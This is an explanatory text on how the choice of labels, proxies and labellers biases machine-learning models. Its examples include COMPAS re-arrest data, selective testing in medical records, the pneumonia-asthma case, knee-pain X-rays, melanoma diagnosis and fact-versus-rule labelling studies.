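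COMPAS narrowly failed for race. The p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be if the model lacked loss discriminance, was 0.0255, above the threshold of 0.025 for two tests. COMPAS would have passed if Coston had tested race alone at the usual threshold of 0.05.

#### What a failure or a pass means

The test limits the risk of passing a bad model but not the risk of failing a good one. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, 20 of which are bad because they lack loss discriminance. The test fails 95% of the bad models, or 19. The regulator has little data, so the test also fails 40% of the 80 good models, or 32. Of the 51 models that fail, only 19 (37%) are bad, while 1 of the 49 that pass is bad.

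Coston therefore treats a failed test as inconclusive and recommends collecting more data first. If the model still fails on a large sample, a lack of data probably isn't the reason. The team then has to find out whether it chose a poor training label or the prediction task itself makes no sense. It shouldn't keep adjusting the model until a version passes, because one may eventually pass by luck.

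Passing the test rules out only the proxies that the team tested. For example, a model with loss discriminance for gender may still be predicting family wealth. The test also doesn't check whether the permissible proxies are appropriate. A model trained on health care costs could pass with cost as the permissible proxy, despite its label bias. Coston makes the same point about re-arrest, which may be a poor measure of crime even if a model predicts it well.

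### How wrong could the proxy be?

Both methods so far compare one recorded outcome with another. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls the link between the recorded outcome and the construct a "measurement model". The function g from the snoring app is an example. Every project has a measurement model, even if it is only the assumption that the recorded outcome and the construct are the same. In 66 of 72 experiments on how people make decisions with AI, researchers made that assumption, along with others that simplify the task.

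A team can't measure the proxy's error, but it can run a sensitivity analysis, in which it assumes different amounts of error and checks when its conclusion changes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) develops a version for tools like COMPAS, where the construct is reoffending and the proxy is arrest.

An invented example shows how it works. The police arrest 40 of 100 released defendants again and don't arrest the other 60. The model had rated 20 of those 60 as high risk, so its false positive rate (the share of people without the outcome whom it wrongly flags) appears to be 20/60, or 33%. Now suppose that h of the 60 did reoffend but the police never caught them. If the model flagged all of them, those flags were correct, and the true rate is

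(20 − h) / (60 − h)

If it flagged none of them, the true rate is

20 / (60 − h)

| Reoffenders without an arrest (h) | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 27% | 36% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 20 | 0% | 50% |

Suppose the true rate in a second group is 38%. The first group's rate is certainly lower if there are at most 7 hidden reoffenders, but it could be higher if there are 8. The team can then ask the more manageable question of whether the police are likely to have missed 8 people.

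Fogliato and colleagues found that some conclusions about COMPAS could change if re-arrest records missed even a few reoffenders. Earlier researchers had found the tool well calibrated by race, because Black and white defendants with the same score had similar re-arrest rates. To simplify the analysis, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that there were no false arrests and that all the reoffenders who escaped re-arrest were white. If these hidden reoffenders made up 4% of white defendants, COMPAS might not be calibrated for actual reoffending, and at 7% it would fail the calibration test whatever their scores. In another version of the test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to change the result if they all scored 8 out of 10, which is unlikely, and 30 were enough when they were spread more evenly across the scores.

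Error in the proxy can also make a tool look worse than it is. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a similar tool seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders when judged by arrests. But it could be well calibrated for actual reoffending if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, extended the method to other fairness measures and other faults in data. The analyst first draws a diagram of what influences the recorded outcome, then sets a limit on the error, such as

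P(proxy ≠ construct) ≤ δ

The analyst assumes that the proxy is wrong in at most a share δ of cases. A program then finds the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure that fit both the data and this limit, and the analyst repeats the calculation with larger values of δ.

In 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use, they found that small errors could make many of the measures uninformative. When they allowed for up to 5% of labels being wrong and up to 5% of the population being missing from an income dataset, unfairness could be as high as the measure allows. Measures that compare only how often each group is selected were least affected, which is unsurprising because they don't use the outcome.

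These are worst cases, and the true error is probably less extreme. An analyst can narrow the range by assuming more, for instance that people of the same race all have the same chance of escaping arrest. But a false assumption would make the conclusion look more secure than it is. Fawkes and colleagues advise starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding them one at a time to see which ones produce the result.

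A team can't rely on recorded labels to reveal bias in those labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted image labels for one group, so the researchers knew the correct labels. In a set of face images, raising the level of corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured performance gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, so the model appeared to become fairer. But the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

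A model's accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as label errors increase. In a simulation with COMPAS data, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed positive labels to negative for the disadvantaged group. With a fifth of those labels changed, one model's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on positive and negative cases) was 0.68, about the same as with no errors. With all of them changed, it fell to 0.55. But Guerdan and colleagues caution that such results depend on the kind of error researchers simulate.

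A team needs outside evidence to judge how much error is realistic. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Arrest records therefore plausibly miss a much larger share of drug offences by white Americans than by Black Americans. Limited evidence suggests that policing has less effect on who gets arrested for violent crime.

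The health care audit passes a simple version of this check. Undiagnosed conditions could close the gap in chronic conditions at the score for automatic enrolment only if White patients had, on average, one more of them than Black patients. That is unlikely because White patients had better access to care. The audit's conclusion is therefore much harder to overturn than the finding that COMPAS is well calibrated.

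### Targets that nobody recorded

None of these methods can supply a target that nobody thought of or recorded. CarCorp, the company that sold leads to car dealers, could have compared its two targets (a dealer's approval and a credit score above 500) and found many applicants who ranked highly on both. Those applicants would have looked like safe choices, even though neither target measured whether they could afford the loan. Sensitivity analysis wouldn't have helped either, because the company would have measured the error against its own idea of a good lead.

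A thought experiment called the Oracle Test can help a project team notice what its targets leave out. The team imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still worry them. Guerdan and colleagues credit the test to Chouldechova and others, who used it to examine a child welfare tool. Even if the snoring app counted every pause in breathing correctly, it would show no problem for an exhausted night-shift worker without apnea. The test reveals this gap only if someone on the team thinks of that worker. The team then has to start recording how tired people are before it can compare tiredness with its existing targets.

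## Deciding which people and facts enter the data

A snoring-app team that decides to record tiredness can choose whom to ask and what to ask them. Most health projects can't choose this way, because they use records that hospitals made while treating people. Doctors have already decided whom to test, how to treat them and what to write down, and those decisions can put an idea of who counts as ill into the data before the team defines illness itself.

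### Patients whom nobody tested

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who was building a model to flag patients at a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut. The first version predicted test results accurately. The data scientist then realised that the patients with test results had already looked ill to a doctor, whereas the team wanted to use the model on everyone who came in. The team considered several workarounds, found none feasible and dropped the project.

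In the selective labels problem, an earlier human decision determines which cases have a label. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) gives examples from outside medicine. A court finds out whether a defendant would commit a crime on release only if a judge releases them, and a bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan.

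Suppose 1,000 patients tell a clinic that they are tired, and the doctors test the 100 who also look pale. The figures in the table are invented.

| Patients | Number | With coeliac disease | Share | Does the clinic know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 20 | 20% | Yes |
| Untested | 900 | 10 | 1.1% | No |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | No |

A model trained on the tested patients would give a tired patient a 20% chance of having the disease, although 3% of all tired patients have it. If the records include tiredness but not paleness, the team can't correct the estimate by adjusting for the recorded facts, because the doctors used paleness to decide whom to test. Testing the model on held-back patients won't reveal the error either, since they also come from the tested group. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that the error rate on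 labelled cases can differ from the true error rate however large the sample is.

The number of untested patients with the disease could be anything from 0 to 900, judging by the clinic's records alone. Balachandar and colleagues narrow the range with outside knowledge. If a public health survey finds that 3% of tired patients have coeliac disease, there should be 30 cases, so about 10 must be among the untested. The survey doesn't show which 10. To help identify them, the researchers also assume that doctors ignore at least one recorded feature, such as height, when choosing which patients at equal risk to test.

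In simulated data, both kinds of outside knowledge generally made the estimates more accurate. The researchers then applied their method to breast cancer in 54,746 British women under 45, an age group that doctors rarely screen. The estimated risks predicted diagnoses, which is encouraging, but the diagnoses leave out any cancers that nobody tested for.

A team can often detect selection by comparing its data with known figures. Another interviewee checked whether the share of patients with a diagnosis code matched the known prevalence of the disease, and took a large mismatch as a sign that the existing definition was unusable. If the test is cheap and safe, a team can also offer it to a random sample of the people doctors had not tested. A team that has no outside figures and can't test anyone else should stop, as the coeliac team did, because nobody could check the model's scores for untested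 people. It might still offer the model for a narrower purpose, such as deciding whom to test first among patients who already look ill.

### Counting a missing test as a normal result

Many teams keep the untested patients in the data and label them healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) calls this "disparate censorship" when doctors apply different standards to different people in deciding whom to test. The rule is

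label = test result × tested

where "tested" is 1 for a patient who had the test and 0 for one who didn't. In the coeliac example, the estimated share of tired patients with the disease falls from 20% to 2%. That is much closer to the true 3%, but it labels 10 ill people as healthy, and they are the same 10 whom the doctors missed.

If untested patients are labeled healthy, a group that doctors test less often will look healthier. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at two American teaching hospitals, matching them on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures, which detect serious infections, for 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients. If the same share of cultures came back positive in both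 groups, the labels would show about 8% fewer infections among Black patients, even if both groups were equally healthy.

The gap was reversed for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, which doctors ordered for 19.3% of Black patients and 17.2% of White patients. The same labelling rule could therefore make a model underestimate infections in Black patients and heart damage in White patients. These differences are small, and Chang and colleagues couldn't measure their effect on a model, because that would require the true diagnoses of untested patients. Leaving race out of the features might not help, since *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

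Feature values can be missing too. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025) cites an evaluation of 107 risk prediction tools built from health records, 49 of which did not account for missing data. A common approach is to fill the gaps with normal values. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) analyses pneumonia records in which no patient has a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, and 91% have a rate of 0, which means that nobody measured it or that somebody assumed it was normal.

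The same dataset uses 0 for patients who didn't have a urea test, a test that helps to detect kidney damage. The model learned that these patients were less likely to die, probably because doctors don't usually order the test for people who seem well. The 0 therefore records a doctor's opinion of the patient. A team can find such gaps by plotting the raw values, and can add a feature for whether the measurement was taken. But the model will then depend partly on doctors' habits, and may become less accurate at a hospital that orders tests differently.

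### Patients whom treatment saved

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One of the programs, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the rule to send these patients home, they would have lost the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

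*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) uses this case to explain target specification bias, a mismatch between the target that decision makers have in mind and the one the labels represent. The doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone got the same care, but the records, though accurate, showed who had died under the care they actually got.

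Suppose that of 100 patients with asthma, 5 die after intensive care, but 30 would have died at home. Of 100 patients without asthma, 11 die after ordinary care, and 15 would have died at home. A model trained on the recorded deaths ranks the patients with asthma as being at lower risk (5 deaths against 11), although they would be twice as likely as the other patients to die if sent home (30 against 15).

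A hospital that finds costs are a poor measure of need can switch to another column in its data, but no column contains the deaths that would have happened under equal care. Collecting more records from the same hospital wouldn't help, because its doctors would still treat asthma the same way. The remedy from the child-welfare example, training only on cases the agency left alone, would probably fail too, because so few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment. Withholding that treatment to get better data would be unethical.

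Caruana and colleagues describe several ways to repair the model, none of them perfect. A team can remove patients with asthma from the training data, but the model then learns nothing about them. It can remove the asthma feature, but this treats these patients as having average risk when their risk at home is higher, and the model could still learn some of the pattern from wheezing, which is also in the data. It can label every patient with asthma as a death, but this confuses receiving care with dying. If the model is simple enough to read, an expert can correct the effect it assigns to asthma by hand.

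The most accurate model in the original project was a neural network. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients because nobody could interpret the neural network. They knew how to fix the network's asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing.

Later work supports that decision. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. They suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more intensive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart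 disease without anyone noticing. The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the less readable methods in the same comparison.

### Tal's comparison with atomic clocks

Tal borrows a solution from metrology, the science of measurement. The official second lasts 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from an undisturbed caesium atom. No laboratory can produce an atom free from gravity, magnetic fields and heat, so no clock fully meets the definition. More than a dozen clocks around the world serve as primary standards, and they tick at slightly different rates.

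Metrologists estimate how far each of these clocks departs from the definition, rather than treating one of them as correct. For example, they vary the density of the caesium atoms, calculate what the frequency would be at zero density, and include the uncertainty of that calculation in the clock's margin of error.

Tal wants developers of medical models to work the same way. They would define the target under ideal conditions, such as equal care for every patient, and then investigate how the hospital's actual care differed. They would report the model's accuracy with a margin for that difference. A model that matches 95% of recorded deaths may be much less accurate about which patients would die under equal care.

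Making a model fairer can also make it more accurate when accuracy is measured against what the doctors wanted to know, although the usual view is that fairness tends to reduce accuracy. If a team moves patients with asthma up the priority list, the model matches the recorded deaths less well, but it gets closer to the doctors' target and directs care to people who need it.

That argument depends on people agreeing about the target. Tal accepts that patients, doctors and insurers may define it differently, so putting a standard of fairness into the definition doesn't determine which standard to use. The comparison is even weaker in practice, because hospitals have no theory of who gets which treatment that is as good as physicists' well-tested theory of caesium atoms, and they can rarely experiment with treatment the way physicists can change conditions in a laboratory. A realistic margin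 of error could therefore be very wide.

A team also has to specify which treatment condition it means. "The same care" could mean antibiotics at home or a bed in intensive care, and patients might rank differently under each. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) distinguishes a person's risk if "untreated" from their risk if doctors "do nothing", and calculates the two differently. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends randomised trials as the best data for such estimates, though ordinary records can serve if analysts properly adjust for the reasons behind each treatment. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* warns that the estimates rest on untestable assumptions.

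Some projects don't need any of this. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know what will happen under the usual care. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that models may be futile or even harmful if they don't estimate the effects of treatment. They argue that such models are meant to estimate how likely an outcome is, not what would change it. This is a fair defence of a forecast, but it doesn't cover a hospital that uses the forecast to withhold treatment, because the hospital is then assuming that the patient would do well untreated.

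### When treatment hides the outcome

Many people are in a coma after their heart stops and doctors restart it. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient dies and nobody finds out whether they would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 such patients from one centre. For 1,429 of them, the outcome under continued treatment was unknown because doctors had limited treatment or something else, such as organ failure, had intervened. A model trained with all of these deaths labelled as failures to recover mostly learns to predict when doctors limit treatment.

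Earlier researchers had asked three to five experts to review each case with an unknown outcome and estimate the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues used these estimates to train and compare models. The table includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 for no recovery). Lower scores are better. The two models that used the experts' estimates also gave extra weight to patients known to have had poor outcomes.

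| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Some weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

AUC alone would not distinguish the three models, but the model trained on known outcomes estimated a far higher chance of recovery for the other patients than the experts did. This matters because a very small chance of recovery, around 1%, can affect whether doctors and families continue treatment.

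A model that agrees with the experts may still be wrong, since they may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment. The model that agreed with them most closely did so partly by giving almost everyone a low chance of recovery, including patients who did recover. The study therefore shows that neither known outcomes nor the experts' estimates can establish which model to trust. Until a hospital has better evidence, it shouldn't use any of these scores as a reason to end treatment.

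The same difficulty arises once a model is in use. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) explains that a sound model can appear to overestimate risk if doctors give extra care to the patients it flags, because fewer of them then fall ill. If doctors instead withhold care from patients with poor predicted chances, more of those patients die and the predictions seem correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) proves that some models harm patients in this way while still distinguishing patients who have good outcomes from those who have bad ones. A hospital should therefore record how doctors responded to each score, and ideally compare patients whose doctors saw the scores with patients whose doctors didn't.

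### What medical records leave out

The pneumonia dataset has 46 features for each patient, including laboratory results, X-ray findings and past illnesses. The only one about how the patient lives is whether they came from a nursing home. Yet the plan for low-risk patients was to send them home with antibiotics and tell them to call if they didn't feel better. This plan is safer if someone at home would notice them getting worse.

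Similarly, the features that Shen and colleagues list for the comatose patients are demographic and clinical, and don't include what the patient would have wanted. The study counts the middle grade of a five-point scale of brain function as a good recovery because patients at that grade often go on improving. Many other studies count it as a poor recovery, and a patient might have agreed with either view.

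These omissions matter most to a team that defines health as the ability to live a decent life, because the records then leave out part of what the team means by health.

Social facts can also enter the data through other features, such as age. In the readable pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump could reflect retirement and the changes in insurance and activity that come with it, and that the second could arise because doctors treat people over 85 differently. They aren't sure of either explanation, and the second jump may be a statistical accident. But ageing alone would probably raise the risk more smoothly, so a sudden jump is a reason to look for a policy or habit that might explain it.

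Many teams knowingly use a stand-in, such as insurance type or postcode in place of income or housing. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* (2025), a review, describes a study that compared a model's error rates by insurance type as well as by race and gender. That can reveal large differences, but the categories are crude. In the United States, a retired judge and a retired cleaner may both be on Medicare. The tenant of a damp basement has the same postcode as the owner of the house above it. Even if postcode predicts illness well, the team won't know whether the cause is bad housing, dirty air or the distance to a doctor, and each would call for different help.

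A team can check how accurate a stand-in is by asking a sample of patients about their income or housing and comparing their answers with the stand-in. It should look especially at the people the project is supposed to help, because a stand-in that is right for most patients could still be wrong for most of that group.

Asking everyone puts their privacy at risk. Even in a dataset without names, neighbours could recognise a 68-year-old woman in a small town who lives alone and works nights. Combining several anonymous databases makes people easier to identify. A team can reduce the risk by asking only questions whose answers would change a decision, and by storing broad categories instead of exact answers. It can also use answers without adding them to the training data. For example, a nurse in a care management programme could ask each candidate who would help them at home. However, the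 nurse would speak only to people the model had already selected, so patients whose troubles were never recorded would still not be asked.

A team shouldn't automate a decision that depends mainly on a fact the team can't collect reliably or has no good reason to demand. The pneumonia model could still estimate the medical risk, but a doctor would have to find out who was at home before discharging a patient.

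## Deciding who labels the cases and what they are asked

Many labels record a person's judgement. A blood test can confirm an infection, but a person has to decide whether a knee is badly worn, a mole looks cancerous or an applicant deserves a place. A model trained on those decisions learns to imitate the people who made them, so a team has to choose whose judgement to record and what question to ask them.

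### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

In the United States, Black people with knee osteoarthritis, which wears down the joint, report much more pain than other patients. The gap hardly shrinks when researchers compare people whose X-rays received the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a severity score from 0 to 4 that radiologists assign. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, perhaps from stress, or from problems inside the knee that the grade misses. The grading scale dates back decades to work on white British populations.

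Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (slides on the National Academies website) tested this by changing the label. They trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in a questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 100. They used data from 2,877 patients for training and another 1,295 for testing. They then measured the difference in pain between groups, first overall and then among people whose X-rays were equally severe by each measure.

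| Gap in pain score | Overall | At the same radiologists' grade | At the same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's score for 43%, or 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). Even the low end of that interval is a large difference.

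The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, which suggests that it was not simply recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and guessing the pain from that. The mix of patients in the training data mattered too. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for only 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse sets averaged 4.9 times.

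Both measures are called "severity" and come from the same image. The radiologist's grade measures how much damage of certain recognised kinds is visible, while the network's score measures how much the image resembles those of people in pain. A hospital's choice between them could affect who gets a new knee, since patients with worse grades are more likely to have surgery. In a simulation that counted the same number of knees as severe under both measures, the share of Black patients' knees that were both severely damaged and severely painful was 11% using the radiologist's grade and 22% using the network's score. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they couldn't see how surgeons made their decisions or whether the extra patients would benefit.

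According to the slides, if an image of the knee predicts pain, then the pain is in the knee. That is reasonable for the part of the pain the network predicts, but its score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. The score also left more than half of the racial gap in pain unexplained, and nobody knows which features of the X-ray the network used. The radiologists still had some influence, because the researchers also trained the network to predict their grade and 18 other features radiologists look for, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns.

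*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical paper, uses the study as an example of an algorithm built to remedy a health disparity. Few teams have the data to repeat the study. According to the slides, every hospital stores X-rays with a radiologist's reading attached, but X-rays paired with the patient's own account of the pain are much harder to find. A team that takes its labels from the hospital archive accepts the radiologist as the authority on severity, probably without discussing it.

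### When pathologists disagree about cancer

Patients can't feel whether a mole is cancerous. Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, seem better placed to judge, but they disagree with one another, especially about small, early cancers. Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and Gilbert Welch, a health researcher, warned in a 2019 medical journal article that machine learning could make this problem worse. They summarise their argument in the Miami Herald article *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*.

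Adamson and Welch are concerned about overdiagnosis, which means finding abnormalities that meet the definition of cancer but would never cause symptoms or death. A model trained on images labelled "cancer" or "not cancer" learns where the pathologists drew the line. It then helps doctors find subtler abnormalities, which lead to more biopsies and more borderline cases for pathologists to judge. Health Imaging quotes them as expecting machine diagnoses to be "more consistent and more replicable" than human ones, but that consistency does not help if the line is in the wrong place.

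The line between atypical moles and melanoma moves over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-examined skin lesions after 20 years without knowing the original diagnosis. They classified about a third of the lesions originally called atypical moles as melanoma. A model trained on the old labels would have learned a different definition of melanoma from one trained on the new labels, although the tissue was the same.

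Experts also disagree with each other at any given time. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) asked eight experienced pathologists to classify 792 suspicious lesions as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 that ended up with the label "non-invasive melanoma". The share of lesions diagnosed as invasive melanoma ranged from 18.8% to 28.9% depending on the pathologist, a difference of about 80 patients.

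The researchers have made these lesions available as a dataset for developing AI, so each one needed a single label. When at least five pathologists agreed, their diagnosis became the label. In the other 72 cases, the most experienced pathologist, who also diagnosed invasive melanoma most often, chose the label. This pathologist's decision determined 34 of the 103 thin invasive melanoma labels in the dataset. Deferring to experience is a sensible way to settle disagreements, but a model trained on the dataset will partly learn that pathologist's threshold for diagnosing invasive melanoma.

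Adamson and Welch would instead use three labels, depending on whether a diverse panel unanimously calls a lesion cancer, unanimously calls it not cancer, or disagrees. Riboldi (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, reports that disputed lesions would get a closer look and possibly gentler treatment. The third label records disagreement that a single cancer-or-not label would lose. But the size of the disputed group depends on the panel, because adding pathologists will leave fewer unanimous cases. Disagreement among pathologists also doesn't show which lesions are harmless. Finding that out requires following patients, but most people diagnosed with melanoma have the lesion removed.

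Later trials show that AI finds more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI support. The figures below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

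| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

The AI group had 65 more cancers in total. The totals would have been about equal if AI had only found cancers that would otherwise have appeared within two years. Some of the extra cancers would have caused illness later, so finding them early may have saved lives, but others may never have caused harm. The drop from 93 to 82 is encouraging but small enough to be due to chance. The Hospitalist's report on earlier results from the trial describes an editorial that urged caution about overdiagnosis. More of the cancers found with AI were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue (25% against 19%).

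Overdiagnosis may be a modest problem in breast screening. In *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, Allegretto reports a British estimate that 3.7% of the cancers found by screening are overdiagnosed. That figure can't settle how many of the extra cancers found with AI are harmless. The trial's false-positive rates, which were about the same in both groups (1.5% and 1.4%), can't settle it either, because an overdiagnosed cancer meets the pathologist's definition and so counts as a correct result.

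### Asking about a fact or asking about a rule

The same labeller can answer differently if a team changes the question. Suppose a block of flats bans large dogs. To detect violations, a team could show people photographs and ask "Is this dog large?", then apply the ban itself. Or it could explain the ban and ask "Does this dog break the rule?" Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

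Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that they don't. They invented four rules, each of which prohibits three features:

- an office or school dress code against high skin exposure, text or images on clothes, and short shorts or skirts
- a school meal policy against high sugar content, a lot of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables
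- a pet code against dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking
- a forum policy against obscene language, threats, and negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion.

For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people judged each item without seeing the rule. They answered three factual questions about whether particular features were present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person said that any of the features was. Another twenty people saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it, then said which features were present.

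People were less likely to find a violation when they were asked directly whether a case broke the rule. The average difference was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 for clothes and comments. The two methods gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. The figure was 63% among meals whose features people disagreed about.

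Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the people answering factual questions had lacked context, since a skirt can be short for an office but not for a party. They told a third group what the judgement was for, such as whether the clothes would suit an office or school, and the difference from direct judgements remained. The difference didn't depend on whether people judged the rule or the features first, or on whether they were asked about breaking the rule or complying with it.

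The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them all against direct judgements. Models trained on the factual answers were less accurate and more likely to report violations where people saw none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20 to 40% random error to the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely train such systems on factual labels, which are cheap and often public, but found only a few documented examples.

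Their explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when an answer could hurt someone. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is a harmless mistake, but wrongly judging that it breaks the rule could make somebody lose their home. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, the effect could be reversed in medicine. A student who labels recordings for the snoring app might tick "stops breathing" only when sure, but tick "should see a doctor" whenever there is any doubt, because missing an illness seems worse than wasting an appointment.

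The results also bear on whether a team can separate the descriptive side of a thick concept from the evaluative side. Balagopalan and colleagues think that people judge violations holistically, in a way that doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. A less drastic reading is that people look for the same features whether they are answering factual questions or judging violations, but want stronger evidence before they accuse anyone. A team could then correct for much of the difference by requiring more "yes" votes on the factual questions. The experiments don't clearly favour either reading.

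The labellers all lived in the United States or Canada and worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The rules were invented, nobody suffered from a wrong answer, and the researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present. The average difference would probably be smaller in a typical set of photographs, which would have more clear cases.

The accuracy results also depend on treating a direct judgement as the right answer. A landlord who wrote the pet code might say that a labeller who excuses a large dog has made a mistake, while the tenant would call that decision common sense. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is correct, but a team has to choose one set of labels to test its model against.

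### Five labellers and four recordings

Suppose five students label four recordings for the snoring app by answering whether the sleeper had a bad night. The team could use the majority's answer, record the share who said "yes", or accept only unanimous answers.

| Recording | "Yes" votes | Majority | Share | Unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Yes | 1.0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | Yes | 0.6 | Unsure |
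| C | 2 | No | 0.4 | Unsure |
| D | 0 | No | 0.0 | No |

The majority rule gives A and B the same label, although two students disagreed about B. It gives B and C opposite labels, although they are only one vote apart.

A majority vote makes sense if there is one right answer and the students sometimes miss it. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply if the students disagree about what a bad night is. Suppose three of them call a night bad if the sleeper's breathing stops, and the other two call it bad if the sleeper keeps waking up. Recording A has both problems, B has only pauses in breathing, C has only waking, and D has neither. If every student applies their own definition perfectly, the votes are exactly those in the table. The majority labels then match the first definition exactly,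 and the second is lost from the data.

Keeping the share preserves a trace of the disagreement. If the model predicts a probability p for recording B and training minimises log loss, the average penalty over the five votes is

−0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.6. With the majority label, the penalty is −ln(p), which pushes p towards 1. But a score of 0.6 could mean that the students were unsure what they heard, or that they were sure and had two definitions. To tell these apart, the team has to store who cast each vote and ask a few of them for their reasons.

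Five votes are also a small sample. If the students were a random sample of a larger population, three "yes" votes out of five would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of that population saying "yes". Balagopalan and colleagues collected 20 labels per item for a similar reason, and note that many large datasets have only a handful. They also trained their models on every individual answer, so they didn't have to choose a voting threshold beforehand.

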